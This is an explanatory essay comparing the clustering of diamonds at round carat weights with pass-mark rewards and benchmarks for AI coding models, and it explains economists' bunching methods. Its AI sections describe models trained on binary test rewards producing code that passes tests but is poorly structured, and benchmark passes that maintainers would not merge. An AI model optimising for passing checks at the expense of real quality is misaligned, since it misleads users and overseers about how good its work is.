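# Round carat weights and AI pass marks: does a threshold lower the quality it does not measure?

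## Diamonds, pass marks and the question they share

Diamonds sell by weight, and the price jumps at certain round weights. A polished stone of 0.99 carat is hard to tell by eye from one of 1.00 carat, but the difference in price can be significant, according to *Diamond Carat Weight*, a buyers' guide from the Gemological Institute of America (GIA), whose grading system the trade uses. Cutters know where the jumps are and have a reputation for accepting a worse cut to reach one of those weights.

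Something similar may happen with computer programs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, asked AI models to extend a small function that adds two numbers so that it would handle more types of number: ordinary integers first, then two kinds of decimal, then very large integers. One typical answer repeats the same line of code four times, once for each type. Another has a single general definition that works for any type. Both pass every unit test (a short automatic check that a piece of code gives the right output for a given input). The difference appears only when somebody needs a fifth type, because a programmer then has to add another definition to the repeated version and alter the library's interface, while the general version needs no change.

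In both cases, a threshold separates results that count from results that don't, without measuring something else of value, such as the cut of the diamond or the structure of the program. Does the threshold lower that unmeasured quality? Economists have for years studied a related question under the name "bunching", which means the clustering of people, firms or products at a threshold. Kleven's review *Bunching* (2016) traces the approach to the study of taxes and notes its spread to other fields.

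### Carat weight, cut and the other Cs

A carat is 200 milligrams, about the weight of a small paper clip. The trade divides it into 100 points of two milligrams each, so a 0.99-carat diamond is one point lighter than a 1.00-carat diamond. If the two have the same proportions, the heavier one is about a third of one per cent wider, because weight grows with the cube of width. GIA can measure this difference because it weighs diamonds to a thousandth of a carat, and it reports the weight to a hundredth.

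Carat weight is one of the "four Cs" the trade uses to describe a diamond. Another is colour, and most stones rate higher the less of it they have, because colourless diamonds are rarer than yellowish or brownish ones. Clarity is the relative absence of flaws inside the stone and on its surface, which graders judge under tenfold magnification.

GIA's *Diamond Cut* describes cut, the remaining C, as how well a stone's facets interact with light, although people often use the word for a stone's shape, such as round, oval or pear. Most of the light that enters the top of a well-proportioned stone comes back out towards the viewer. If the proportions are bad, the light escapes through the bottom and the stone looks dark. GIA grades the cut of round brilliants, the standard round shape, as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair or Poor. The grade takes in brightness, flashes of colour, sparkle, polish,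 symmetry and durability. It also takes in weight relative to apparent size, since a stone with too deep a base can look small for its weight.

Laboratories grade cut, the quality that cutters supposedly sacrifice, and buyers pay for it. "Unmeasured quality" here means a quality that the pass decision ignores, even if someone measures or prices it elsewhere. Cut is unmeasured only in the sense that a 1.00-carat stone counts as a one-carat stone whether its cut is Excellent or Poor. A cutter who gives up cut to save weight loses some of what buyers would pay for a better cut, which limits how much cut is worth giving up.

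AI-written code may have no such second account. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of techniques for improving code from language models, found that only 15 of 124 studies measured any quality besides those their technique was meant to improve. If a method in one of the other 109 made programs faster but harder to read, the study would not have shown it.

### Notches, kinks and pass marks

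Larger diamonds cost more per carat than small ones because they are rarer. GIA gives the example of a one-carat stone at $6,000 and a two-carat stone of similar quality at $15,000, or $7,500 a carat. According to GIA's *Origins of The Carat System*, the price per carat also goes up markedly at what the trade calls "magic sizes", especially one carat, because more buyers want stones of those weights. Without that extra demand, the price per carat could rise smoothly with weight.

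Economists call such a jump in a payoff schedule a notch, and a change in only the slope a kink. Suppose that stones under one carat sell for $5,000 a carat and stones of one carat or more sell for $5,500 a carat. A 0.99-carat stone then sells for $4,950 and a 1.00-carat stone for $5,500. Of the $550 difference, $50 pays for two more milligrams of diamond at the lower rate, and the other $500 is the notch. If the higher rate applied only to the weight above one carat, the schedule would have a kink instead. A 1.00-carat stone would sell for $5,000 and a 1.01-carat stone for $5,055. Each extra hundredth of a carat would add $55 rather than $50, but the price would not jump at one carat.

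Tax law is full of both notches and kinks. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, describes an American credit for retirement saving under which a married couple with an income of $30,000 got back half of what they saved, on savings of up to $2,000. At $30,001 they got back a fifth, so one more dollar of income could cost them $600. Here the reward lies below the threshold, whereas for diamonds it lies at the threshold and above, but the structure is the same. Legislators can also replace a notch with kinks. A credit of $8,000 for first-time home buyers originally ended abruptly at an income of $75,000 for single people, but when Congress extended it in 2010, it made the credit shrink gradually as income rose. Slemrod's examples from outside government include bonuses for hitting a sales target and charities that give donors grander titles for gifts above a certain size.

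A pass mark is a threshold that turns a continuous score into pass or fail. It creates a notch, meaning a jump in someone's payoff at the threshold, whenever something of value depends on passing. If nobody acts on the result, there is no jump and no reason to expect a response.

The gem trade now has more literal pass marks. Since October 2025, GIA has sorted laboratory-grown diamonds into two classes. Under GIA's *Laboratory-Grown Diamond Assessment Criteria* (2025), a stone is Premium only if it meets the Premium standard on clarity, colour, polish, symmetry and cut. If it meets only the lower standard on any of these, it is Standard, and a stone that falls below that gets no assessment. GIA's announcement, *Quality assessment for D-to-Z laboratory-grown diamonds* (2025), gives the reason that most such stones fall within a very narrow range of colour and clarity. Unlike the one-carat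 threshold, this pass mark takes cut into account. But a stone that barely qualifies as Premium gets the same label as one that far exceeds the requirements.

### How an AI model meets a pass mark

Training a language model means adjusting the vast number of values it contains. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In pre-training, the model acquires general knowledge from an enormous body of text and other material. Developers then refine it in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a procedure gives each one a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the values to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences. For mathematics and programming, it often comes from an automatic check, since a computer can verify a final answer or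 run a program.

That check can be a pass mark. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a short teaching example of a reward for code. The computer runs a candidate program against a set of tests and returns 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. Because this reward is binary, a program that passes nine of ten tests earns 0, the same as one that passes none. Under a pass-rate reward, equal to the share of tests passed, it would earn 0.9. The example also has a time limit, set by default at three seconds. A run that finishes in 2.9 seconds can earn the full reward and one that needs 3.1 earns nothing, although speed is as continuous as weight. The reward does not depend on whether a human could read the program.

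Pass marks are also used in evaluation, where people test a model without adjusting it. Zhu and colleagues note that the best-known coding benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, which draws real problems from 12 software projects, count a task as solved if the model's code passes a fixed set of tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines the difference between passing those tests and being accepted by a project's maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Bengio and colleagues use the broader term "evaluation gap" for the tendency of test results to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Pass marks are at most one cause of that gap, because a test with a continuous score would also mislead if its tasks were too tidy.

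A pass mark could do damage in different ways in training and evaluation. In training, it acts on the model directly, because the reward determines how the model's parameters change. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model representing the threshold, whereas a diamond cutter reads the price list and plans accordingly. In evaluation, the mark doesn't change the model being tested, so any effect depends on what people do with the result. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets the specification, so a mark first used as a test can indirectly become a training target. A low score is sometimes better for the developer. Some developers have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, so it is cheaper to stay below that threshold, as with the retirement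 credit.

### Three claims in one question

The suspicion that thresholds spoil what they do not measure bundles together three claims, which need different evidence.

**Agents gather at the threshold.** Economists use "agent" for whoever or whatever responds to an incentive, such as a taxpayer, a diamond cutter or a model in training. For diamonds, the claim is that too many stones weigh 1.00 carat or just above, and too few weigh just below. This assumes that a continuous quantity underlies the threshold, as weight does for diamonds. For a program, the nearest thing may be the number of tests it passes or its running time, and sometimes there is no good candidate.

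The gathering of diamonds at round carat weights does not show that cutters gave up unmeasured quality to reach them. A cutter might reach 1.00 carat by choosing a different piece of rough or planning the cuts better, and the finished stone might be as bright as any other. There is still a general reason to suspect a loss of quality. Slemrod credits the economist Yoram Barzel with the point, made in 1976, that a tax can never cover every dimension of a good, so people shift from the taxed attributes to the untaxed ones. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, a new kind of motorcycle appeared, with three wheels and long benches at the back for up to eight passengers. Finding out whether cutters make a similar trade, and at what rate, requires measuring the stones.

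**Another scoring rule would do better.** Even if cutters sacrifice cut to reach one carat, the threshold may not be responsible for all of the loss. A smooth price per carat would still reward them for keeping weight, but at every weight rather than mainly near one carat. The claim is therefore meaningless until someone names the alternative rule. Economists disagree about whether smooth rules are better. Slemrod concludes that notches in taxes are inferior to smoother schedules unless they save on administration or are easier for people to notice. In *Notches* (1984), Blinder and Rosen accept that some notches deserve their bad reputation, but use simulations to show that a notched subsidy or tax can encourage or discourage an activity more effectively than a linear one. Both works deal with public policy, where the designer cares about the taxed or subsidised activity itself, so neither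 settles what happens to a quality the rule doesn't measure.

### What "pulls down" can mean

The claim that a threshold lowers a quality can mean that the quality is lower than it was before, lower than it would have been without the threshold, or slower to improve than the quality the threshold measures. People easily confuse these meanings, but one can be true while another is false.

Suppose, with invented figures, that developers train AI models for a year on a pass mark for correctness. The correctness of the models' code rises from 50 to 90 and its readability from 50 to 60, but readability would have reached 70 under a different reward. Readability has then improved by ten points, a quarter as much as correctness, and is ten points lower than it could have been. If the other reward would have raised readability only to 55, the pass mark has helped readability, even though readability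 still lags far behind correctness.

Only the comparison with a world without the threshold concerns cause and effect, and it is the hardest to make because nobody observes that world. The other two comparisons can be made from records alone. METR, for instance, compares how quickly successive models have improved as judged by an automatic grader and by project maintainers. A difference between those rates would fit a harmful pass mark, but it would fit equally well with the simpler explanation that some qualities are harder to teach.

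## How a notch makes agents pile up, and how economists measure it

Economists cannot observe the diamond market without its price jump at one carat, but they may be able to reconstruct a small part of that market. A threshold mostly affects choices close to it. A cutter whose stone will weigh 0.85 carat is unlikely to reach 1.00, and one whose stone will weigh 1.15 is already past it. The numbers of stones at those weights should therefore be about the same with or without the jump. An economist can use them to estimate how many stones there would have been near one carat without the jump, and compare that estimate with the actual count.

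### One hundred stones at every weight

Suppose that if the price rose smoothly with weight, cutters would produce 100 stones at every hundredth of a carat around one carat. This is the expected distribution. The stone counts and the costs that follow are invented. Each stone has a best weight for its cutter, which depends on the shape of the rough crystal and a steady price of $5,000 a carat. The cutter can make the stone heavier only by accepting a worse cut, more work or some other drawback.

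The loss from departing from the best plan grows faster than the departure itself. Suppose one extra hundredth of a carat costs $20, after counting the $50 that the added weight brings in, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from the plan. Two hundredths then cost $80, three $180, four $320, five $500 and six $720.

Now add a notch of $500 at one carat. A cutter whose best plan gave 0.99 carat can collect the $500 for a loss of $20, and will. A cutter at 0.94 would lose $720 to gain $500, and leaves the stone alone. At 0.95 the loss equals the gain. Economists call the agent in this position the marginal buncher, and the whole method depends on the condition that defines it:

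payoff at the threshold = best payoff available away from the threshold

In the example, the condition is 20 × D² = 500, where D is the distance moved in hundredths of a carat, so D is 5. If indifferent cutters also move, all 500 stones expected at 0.95 to 0.99 carat end up at 1.00.

| Weight in carats | Stones expected | Stones if every cutter responds | Stones if 40% never respond |
|---|---|---|---|
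| 0.94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.95 to 0.99, at each weight | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 600 | 400 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The excess at 1.00 carat equals the missing mass below it, because every extra stone came from a lower weight. An economist who has only the actual counts can work backwards from this. With B for the excess, h for the height of the expected distribution and D for the distance that the marginal buncher moved,

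B ≈ h × D

Dividing 500 extra stones by 100 stones per hundredth of a carat gives a distance of five hundredths. If the marginal buncher gave up $500 to move that far, and costs grow with the square of the distance, the first hundredth costs $20. Economists can thus use the size of the pile to work out how hard it is for cutters to change a stone's weight.

In actual data, some crystals are more awkward to cut than others, so a few cutters at 0.98 will stay there while others move up from 0.93. The hole then fills in gradually with distance from the threshold, and B divided by h gives an average distance. Some cutters also ignore the premium entirely. If 40% do, only 300 extra stones arrive, and the same arithmetic gives a distance of three hundredths of a carat and a cost of about $56 for the first hundredth, nearly three times the true figure.

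### Saez and the kinks in American taxes

The modern method began with kinks, where the payoff changes slope without jumping. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) used American tax returns to estimate the elasticity of reported income, which here means the percentage by which it rises when the share people keep of an extra dollar rises by one per cent. When the tax rate goes up at some income, a person who would have earned slightly more has a reason to stop there, because they would keep less of each further dollar. If people are very responsive, the pile is larger because it also includes people who would have earned further above that income.

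Saez found only two piles. One was at the income where people start to owe income tax. For married couples in the 1960s, the tax rate rose there from zero to an average of 16%, and he estimated an elasticity of 0.170, as Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) recount in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*. At that elasticity, a 16% tax lowers income by about 3%. The other pile, made up entirely of self-employed people, was at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners that grows with their earnings up to that point and then stops growing.

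When wage earners don't pile up at a kink, economists can't tell from the kink alone whether they don't care about the change in the credit, can't choose their hours, or have never heard of it. Chetty, Friedman and Saez found that self-employed people were more likely to report exactly the income at the first kink in some ZIP codes than in others. They estimated that earnings in the range where the credit grows had an elasticity of 0.21 across the country and 0.58 in neighbourhoods where people knew more about the credit.

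### Notches in Pakistan's income tax

Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, saw that notches could be used to estimate these frictions and elasticities in a way that kinks could not. The full study is in Waseem's collection *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*. Pakistan taxed a person's entire income at a single rate, which rose at certain incomes. At an income of 500,000 rupees, earning one more rupee added 12,500 rupees to a self-employed person's tax bill and 5,000 to a wage earner's. The schedule had 13 such notches for the self-employed and 20 for wage earners. The tax authority supplied every personal return filed for the tax years 2006 to 2009, about four million observations.

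A self-employed person who earns 505,000 rupees could earn 5,000 less and have at least 7,500 rupees more after tax, as well as more free time. Nobody who understood the tax schedule and could adjust their income would stay in this range, whatever their taste for work and money. Economists call such a range strictly dominated. People still in it are not responding to the notch, so Kleven and Waseem divided their number by the number expected there without the notch to get the share who were unresponsive.

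To estimate the expected numbers, they sorted incomes into bins of 500 rupees, fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the notch, and extended the curve across the gap. The lower edge of the gap was easy to see because the pile was sharp. They set the upper edge where the missing mass equalled the excess.

Many self-employed people report incomes in even thousands whether or not a notch is nearby. All the notches were at round numbers, so part of each pile was not a response to the tax. Kleven and Waseem therefore ran the analysis on people who did not round, and for the full sample they subtracted the excess found at similar round numbers without a notch. The same problem arises when counting diamonds at 1.00 carat.

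More people than expected reported incomes just below every notch, and fewer than expected reported incomes just above it. Among self-employed people who did not round, the excess at the four notches that allowed a clean analysis was 1.7 to 5.5 times the expected height. Even so, 51% to 86% of the people in the dominated stretches had not responded. For wage earners, the piles were smaller and the unresponsive share was as high as 90%. Misunderstanding was part of the reason. Among the self-employed, 15% to 30% of those in dominated stretches had calculated a tax bill that didn't match their reported income, compared with 5% to 10% of those just below the notches.

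To correct for people who don't respond, economists divide the excess by the share who do. In the diamond example, dividing 300 by 0.6 gives 500, the number of stones that would have moved if every cutter had responded. Kleven and Waseem found that the corrected piles were two to seven times as large as the actual ones. The corrected piles were also almost the same size from notch to notch, although the actual piles differed a lot. This suggests that the notches differed mainly in how many people failed to respond.

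The correction assumes that people further from the notch are as likely to be unresponsive as those just above it. People further away are probably less responsive, because they gain less by moving, so the method gives a lower bound. For an upper bound, Kleven and Waseem used the income at which the actual and expected distributions meet again. This treats everyone who remains between the notch and that income as having failed to respond.

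The resulting elasticities were modest. For the self-employed, most of the lower bounds were between 0.05 and 0.15 and most of the upper bounds between 0.10 and 0.25. For wage earners they were generally around 0.05 or less. Yet the same estimates implied that self-employed people near a notch would change their income by 5% to 15% if nothing held them back. Kleven and Waseem's approximate formula shows how both can be true:

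elasticity ≈ (proportional change in income)² ÷ (proportional fall in the share of income kept)

If people cut their income by 5% to avoid losing 2.5% of what they keep, the elasticity is 0.05² ÷ 0.025, or 0.1. At a notch, a small change in income earns a large reward, so even people who barely respond to ordinary tax rates will change their income a lot to end up on the better side.

### Below the line or above it

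Pakistan's income tax rewarded people for being at or below a threshold, so they piled up at or just under it and left a gap just above. A price premium at a round carat weight has the opposite effect. Cutters gain by reaching that weight from below, so diamonds pile up at or just above it and the gap is just below.

Bunching from below occurs in taxes too. Another of Waseem's essays examines Pakistani companies, which paid the larger of 35% of their profits and 0.5% of their turnover. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover. A company that reported a lower profit paid tax on turnover, so it saved nothing by exaggerating its costs. Many companies that would otherwise have reported lower profits reported about 1.43%. When the government dropped the turnover tax in 2008, the pile disappeared and more companies reported profits below that level. The government brought the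 tax back the next year, and when it doubled the rate in 2010, the pile moved to 2.86%. These changes are stronger evidence than a fitted curve because they show what companies reported when the threshold was removed or moved.

The direction of the notch affects what an economist can learn. Someone earning just above a tax notch can gain both money and leisure by earning less. A cutter with a 0.99-carat stone has to give something up to reach 1.00, and however large the premium, the sacrifice could exceed it if the crystal is awkward enough. So no weight just below one carat is strictly dominated. If 40 stones remain at 0.99 where the economist expected 100, their cutters may have overlooked the premium or correctly judged that it wasn't worth the trouble. An economist therefore can't apply Kleven and Waseem's correction for unresponsive people to diamonds without some independent knowledge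 of what cutters can do.

### What the size of a pile cannot settle

All these calculations depend on the expected distribution, which nobody can observe at the threshold. Suppose rough crystals happened to come in sizes suited to cutting one-carat stones, so that the true expected number was 250 stones at each nearby weight. An excess of 500 would then mean that the marginal buncher had moved only two hundredths of a carat, and the first hundredth would cost $125 instead of $20.

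In an example this simple, the hole would show the answer, since it would cover two weights instead of five. A kink leaves no hole, because people who would have earned well above the threshold also reduce their incomes a little and fill the space that the bunchers left.

At a kink, economists have one equation, for the size of the pile, and two unknowns, the elasticity and the distribution of people's preferences. Blomquist and colleagues proved that for any positive elasticity, some smooth distribution of preferences reproduces the observed incomes exactly, so the incomes alone can't determine the elasticity. Saez had avoided this problem by assuming that the distribution followed a straight line across the range of people who bunch. Defenders of this assumption argued that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. Blomquist and colleagues replied that this argument is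 circular, because the length of the range depends on the elasticity economists are trying to find.

They then reworked Saez's case of the 1960s couples under the weaker assumption that the density of preferences near the kink stays between its values at the two edges of the range left out of the fit. Researchers often choose the width of that range by looking at a graph.

| Income left out on each side of the kink | Estimate by Saez's method | Lowest possible elasticity | Highest possible elasticity |
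|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.088 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| $2,000 | 0.157 | 0 | 0.385 |
| $3,000 | 0.335 | 0 | 0.908 |
| $4,000 | 0.390 | 0 | 1.516 |

An elasticity of zero would mean that taxes do not affect people's incomes, and one of 1.5 would mean that high taxes are very costly.

Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, agree about kinks but found that the size of the problem varies. For self-employed married people at the Earned Income Tax Credit kink, Saez's method gives an elasticity of 0.77. When they assumed only a limit on how steeply the distribution could rise or fall, the elasticity could be as low as 0.48. Under one standard formula, the best top tax rate is 37% for an elasticity of 0.77 and 48% for 0.48. For self-employed people who were not married, the estimates changed little under different assumptions.

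Economists disagree more about notches. Bertanha and colleagues proved that a notch can identify the elasticity without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, because the far edge of the hole shows where the marginal buncher would otherwise go. The proof assumes that everybody responds perfectly. Blomquist and colleagues object that it also relies on a particular formula for people's preferences, and that real data rarely contain an empty gap. The Pakistani data support the second objection, at least for the self-employed, whose numbers dropped above each notch without leaving a large hole.

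Several economists have since tried to fix the method. Song (2024) shows that the elasticity can be recovered if the expected distribution is analytic, meaning that any part of the curve determines the rest. Many familiar curves are analytic, but economists still have to assume this about a part of the distribution they cannot observe. Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, proposes following the same people over several years, because comparisons within a single year can go wrong when incomes depend on their past values or when the threshold causes people to drop out of the data. Moore uses the pile to predict the effects of certain changes to tax brackets without estimating the elasticity.

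The most promising replies use information from outside the distorted data. In *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, Goff assumes that the expected distribution does not change too abruptly, and from this derives upper and lower limits for the average response. He tested the assumption on 27 published studies. Two thirds of them included a comparison distribution, such as incomes before a reform, and in nearly all of these the assumption appeared to hold by eye. Formal tests found violations in a substantial minority, but the violations were mostly small and occurred mainly where people were choosing something other than an amount of money. Carat weight is not an amount of money, so the assumption of a smooth expected distribution of diamonds deserves some suspicion.

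Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets*, show how much it helps to know the comparison distribution. They studied self-employed Norwegians around the top tax threshold and allowed people to differ in their responsiveness. Their limits on the elasticity were often narrow, and the average elasticity was at most 0.161. But they obtained the comparison distribution by extending a fitted curve, so the narrow limits are reliable only if that curve is accurate, although the results changed little when they used less of it.

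Most of this dispute does not affect whether economists can tell that agents respond at all. Blomquist and colleagues accept that a pile at a kink shows a response if preferences vary smoothly, and disagree only about how much more it reveals. An economist needs a much weaker assumption to tell whether cutters aim for one carat than to estimate how much a cutter would give up for another $100.

### Moving and paying for it

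Even a perfectly measured pile does not show how people got there. Saez notes that a simple model of tax evasion can account for the self-employed people at the Earned Income Tax Credit kink. They may have changed how much they worked, or only how much income they reported. Both responses would produce the same pile, but the second may change nothing except the tax bill.

The companies Waseem studied faced a similar choice. They could reach the 1.43% threshold by producing less, which cut their least profitable sales, or by exaggerating their costs less. If they had changed only their output, the elasticity of output would have to be between 15 and 133, depending on the group of companies, which is far too high to be realistic. If they had changed only their reported costs, the piles would imply that evasion fell by an amount worth between 15% and 67% of taxable profits. Waseem could not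 choose between these explanations from the shape of the pile, but he knew from the tax rules that the threshold barely altered the incentive to produce and greatly altered the incentive to cheat.

The 500 cutters in the invented example lost an average of $220 each by stretching their stones to 1.00 carat. None lost more than $500, because the premium would not have covered a larger loss. The counts show that the cutters moved, but not whether the loss came from extra hours at the polishing wheel, a costlier piece of rough or a duller diamond.

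## Round carat weights: the price jump and the pile-up of stones

Retailers' stock lists show that diamonds cluster sharply at round weights. For *Pricing Anomalies in the Market for Diamonds*, Scott and Yelowitz (2010) collected the prices and attributes of diamonds for sale at three large online retailers in July 2005. At Blue Nile, one of the three, the number of round-cut diamonds changed abruptly between weights only a hundredth of a carat apart.

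| Just below the mark | Stones | At the mark | Stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 carat | 47 | 0.50 carat | 1,030 |
| 0.99 carat | 14 | 1.00 carat | 1,022 |
| 1.99 carats | 1 | 2.00 carats | 158 |

In 2005, Blue Nile had 73 times as many stones at 1.00 carat as at 0.99. The two weights differ by only 2 milligrams and no geological process explains the gap, so either cutters aim for the round weight or the lighter stones sell much sooner. Kenny searched the same site for *Where are the price jumps?*, a 2012 thread on a diamond forum, and still found 1,387 round stones at 1.00 carat but only 22 at 0.99.

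The price jump is harder to measure than the pile-up, because two stones of different weights usually differ in other ways too. Scott and Yelowitz therefore used a regression, an equation that splits each stone's price into parts for its various attributes. In outline, the price rises smoothly with weight, and colour, clarity and cut each raise or lower it. A separate term measures any sudden rise at a round weight. That rise is the premium buyers pay for reaching the round weight, beyond the ordinary value of the extra weight, when the stones have the same grades.

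At Blue Nile, the premium was 17.5% at half a carat and 10.0% at one carat. Across the three retailers, the highest half-carat premium was above 18%, and the one-carat premium ranged from 5% to 10%. At 1.50 carats, the estimated premium at one of the other retailers was negative, which would mean that reaching that weight made a stone cheaper. It seems more likely that this retailer charged little or nothing extra and that the estimate was imprecise.

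There are only 14 stones at 0.99 carat and one at 1.99, so these estimates depend heavily on stones a few hundredths of a carat lighter. They are also reliable only if the grades record everything that buyers care about. A trader in Kenny's thread said that the few 0.99s on sale are mostly failed or repaired one-carat stones, with faults elsewhere, usually in the cut. But Joshua Freedman, an analyst at Rapaport, which publishes dealers' price list, said on a podcast from the broker Charles Schwab that stones just under a round weight are often the best cut. The estimated premium would be too large if the grades miss some of the faults, and too small if they miss some of the better cutting.

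### How many stones are missing

Estimating the missing mass requires counts of stones on both sides of one carat. Hadley Wickham collected details of 53,940 round diamonds from the web in 2007, according to *Data in the sky at night*, a book chapter about the data. The counts near one carat are as follows.

| Weight in carats | Stones | Average per hundredth of a carat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,485 | 1,485 |
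| 0.91 | 570 | 570 |
| 0.92 to 0.99 | 708 | 89 |
| 1.00 | 1,558 | 1,558 |
| 1.01 | 2,242 | 2,242 |
| 1.02 to 1.04 | 1,881 | 627 |
| 1.05 to 1.10 | 1,887 | 315 |

If there would have been 300 stones at each hundredth of a carat without the price jump, close to the average from 1.05 to 1.10 carats, there should be 2,400 stones from 0.92 to 0.99 carat. There are 708, so about 1,700 are missing, or 70% of the expected number. The excess from 1.00 to 1.04 carats is about 4,200 stones. Dividing that excess by 300 implies that the stones that moved furthest gained 0.14 carat, which would mean that cutters were getting a full carat from stones they would otherwise have cut to 0.86 carat.

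The assumed 300 stones at each weight is probably too low, since small diamonds are more common than large ones. With 400, the missing mass rises to about 2,500, the excess falls to about 3,700, and the distance shrinks to nine hundredths. The excess is still much larger than the missing mass, so the simple model, in which every extra stone comes from the visible gap, doesn't fit.

One difficulty is that stones also pile up at 0.90 carat, which is another price threshold. A cutter might take a crystal that would naturally yield 0.87 carat to either 0.90 or one carat, so there is no undisturbed range just below one carat from which to estimate the expected distribution. The usual correction for round numbers, which *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) also recommends, helps little here because many round carat weights have their own price jumps. The counts are good evidence that most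 of the stones expected just below one carat are absent, but they don't reliably show how far cutters moved them.

The most common weight in the table is 1.01 carats, not 1.00. The price list may be part of the reason. Its specification excludes exact ".00" weights from 1.00 carat upwards (Rapaport, 2025), so a stone of exactly one carat doesn't qualify for the list price of its band. If dealers already followed that rule in 2007, cutters had a reason to finish slightly above one carat.

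A stone labelled 1.00 carat can also lose very little weight before it stops counting as a one-carat stone. GIA's *Nine Things About Diamond Carat Weight You Need to Know* (2018) explains that the laboratory rounds a weight up to the next hundredth only if the thousandths digit is 9, so a stone of 0.999 carat counts as 1.00 and one of 0.998 counts as 0.99. A stone labelled 1.01 weighs at least 1.009 carats, so, unlike one labelled 1.00, it can lose a full hundredth of a carat when somebody polishes out a chip and still count as a one-carat stone. Cutters can't put diamond back, so it makes sense for them to leave a margin.

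### Why buyers pay for a round number

Scott and Yelowitz attribute the premium to conformism. Many larger diamonds go into engagement rings, and a man who proposes may want the ring to show that he is a desirable husband. In a model by the economist Douglas Bernheim, people who care about their reputation settle on a single standard of behaviour, often at a conspicuous point such as a round number. If the standard is one carat, a 0.99-carat diamond falls short, even though nobody can see the difference. Freedman similarly says that people don't want to have to explain that their diamond is actually 2.99 carats.

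But a price can jump at a round number even if buyers aren't trying to impress anyone. Someone who knows little about diamonds may ask for "a one-carat stone" as a rule of thumb and never see a 0.98-carat one. People also tend to pay most attention to the leftmost digit of a number. NBER's *Limited Attention in the Car Market* reports that Lacetera, Pope and Sydnor found this habit in more than 22 million wholesale used-car transactions. Prices dropped at each 10,000-mile mark from 10,000 to 100,000 miles. Status probably doesn't explain these drops, since a car with 69,900 miles is unlikely to bring its owner more social standing than one with 70,100.

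A focus on whole numbers would explain the price jump at one carat better than the one at half a carat, where the digit before the decimal point stays at zero. Yet Blue Nile's premium was larger at half a carat. Buyers might think of those weights as 49 and 50 points, so that the first digit changes, but it would also change at other tenths of a carat.

A dealer who sees nothing special in a one-carat stone will still pay more for it if the next customer will, which may be why the jumps also appear in wholesale prices. *A Hedonic Index for Collectables Arising from Modelling Diamond Prices* (Fisher and Lee, 2023) reports jumps at 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 carats in weekly wholesale listings going back to 2015. The price rises far more from 0.99 to 1.00 carat than from 1.00 to 1.01, whatever the stone's other characteristics. Resale can spread a premium through the trade, but it can't explain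 why the premium is at one carat. The resale value isn't secure either. A dealer in Kenny's thread warned that if a stone reached 1.00 carat through a cutting trick that the trade later rejects, buyers may value it as a 0.90-carat stone, or even a 0.80.

Kenny's counts also suggest that price categories matter separately from the appeal of the numbers. There were 16 round stones at 0.69 carat and 3,144 at 0.70, although 0.70 carat has no obvious romantic significance. There were more stones at 0.24 carat (262) than at 0.25 (206), even though GIA includes a quarter of a carat among the "magic sizes". A trader explained that dealers sell everything from about 0.23 to 0.27 carat as quarter-carat stones, so cutters aim for the edge of the group. Another contributor thought the price list influences how dealers trade, which influences how cutters cut.

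These explanations are compatible. Couples may have made one carat special, and dealers may have added price jumps at other weights when they sorted stones into groups. A cutter only needs to know at which weights the price jumps.

### The premium lasts, but it moves

Kenny predicted in 2012 that the difference in numbers would shrink within ten years as buyers learned about cut from the internet. In *Understanding diamond pricing using unconditional quantile regressions* (2013), Vaillant and Wolff studied 112,080 certified diamonds on sale online in the first week of July 2011 and found that prices still increased significantly at round weights. They also estimated that a stone 1% heavier cost 1.94% more on average, with a steeper rise among more expensive stones. Going from 0.99 to 1.00 carat makes a stone about 1% heavier, so on that average the extra weight would raise the price by about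 2%. Blue Nile's 10% premium in 2005 came on top of the ordinary value of the weight.

More recent evidence comes from the Rapaport list, which gives one price per carat for each weight band. Rapaport's *Oversize Me* tracks the price steps between bands for round stones of colour G (nearly colourless) and clarity VS2 (minor flaws, visible under magnification).

| Step in price per carat | 7 January 2022 | Early 2025 |
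|---|---|---|
| From 0.90–0.99 to 1.00–1.49 carats | 48% | 29% |
| From 1.00–1.49 to 1.50–1.99 carats | 26% | 65% |
| From 1.50–1.99 to 2.00–2.99 carats | 41% | 52% |
| From 2.00–2.99 carats to the 3-carat band | 42% | 56% |

Over three years, the largest step moved from one carat to 1.50. The percentages aren't comparable with Scott and Yelowitz's premiums, because each step is the difference between two bands, and asking prices also vary within a band. Sellers charge more per carat for a stone of 0.95 to 0.99 carat than for one of 0.90 to 0.94, although the list puts both in the same band. Buyers therefore face a smaller jump between 0.99 and 1.00 carat than the step on the list.

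Changes like these could test cutters' behaviour better than any single count. When Pakistan doubled its turnover tax, the cluster of companies moved to the new threshold. If cutters respond to prices in the same way, the clustering of newly cut stones at one carat should have weakened after 2022, and the clustering at 1.50 carats should have grown. Testing this would require counts of newly cut stones from both dates, adjusted for changes in the supply of rough.

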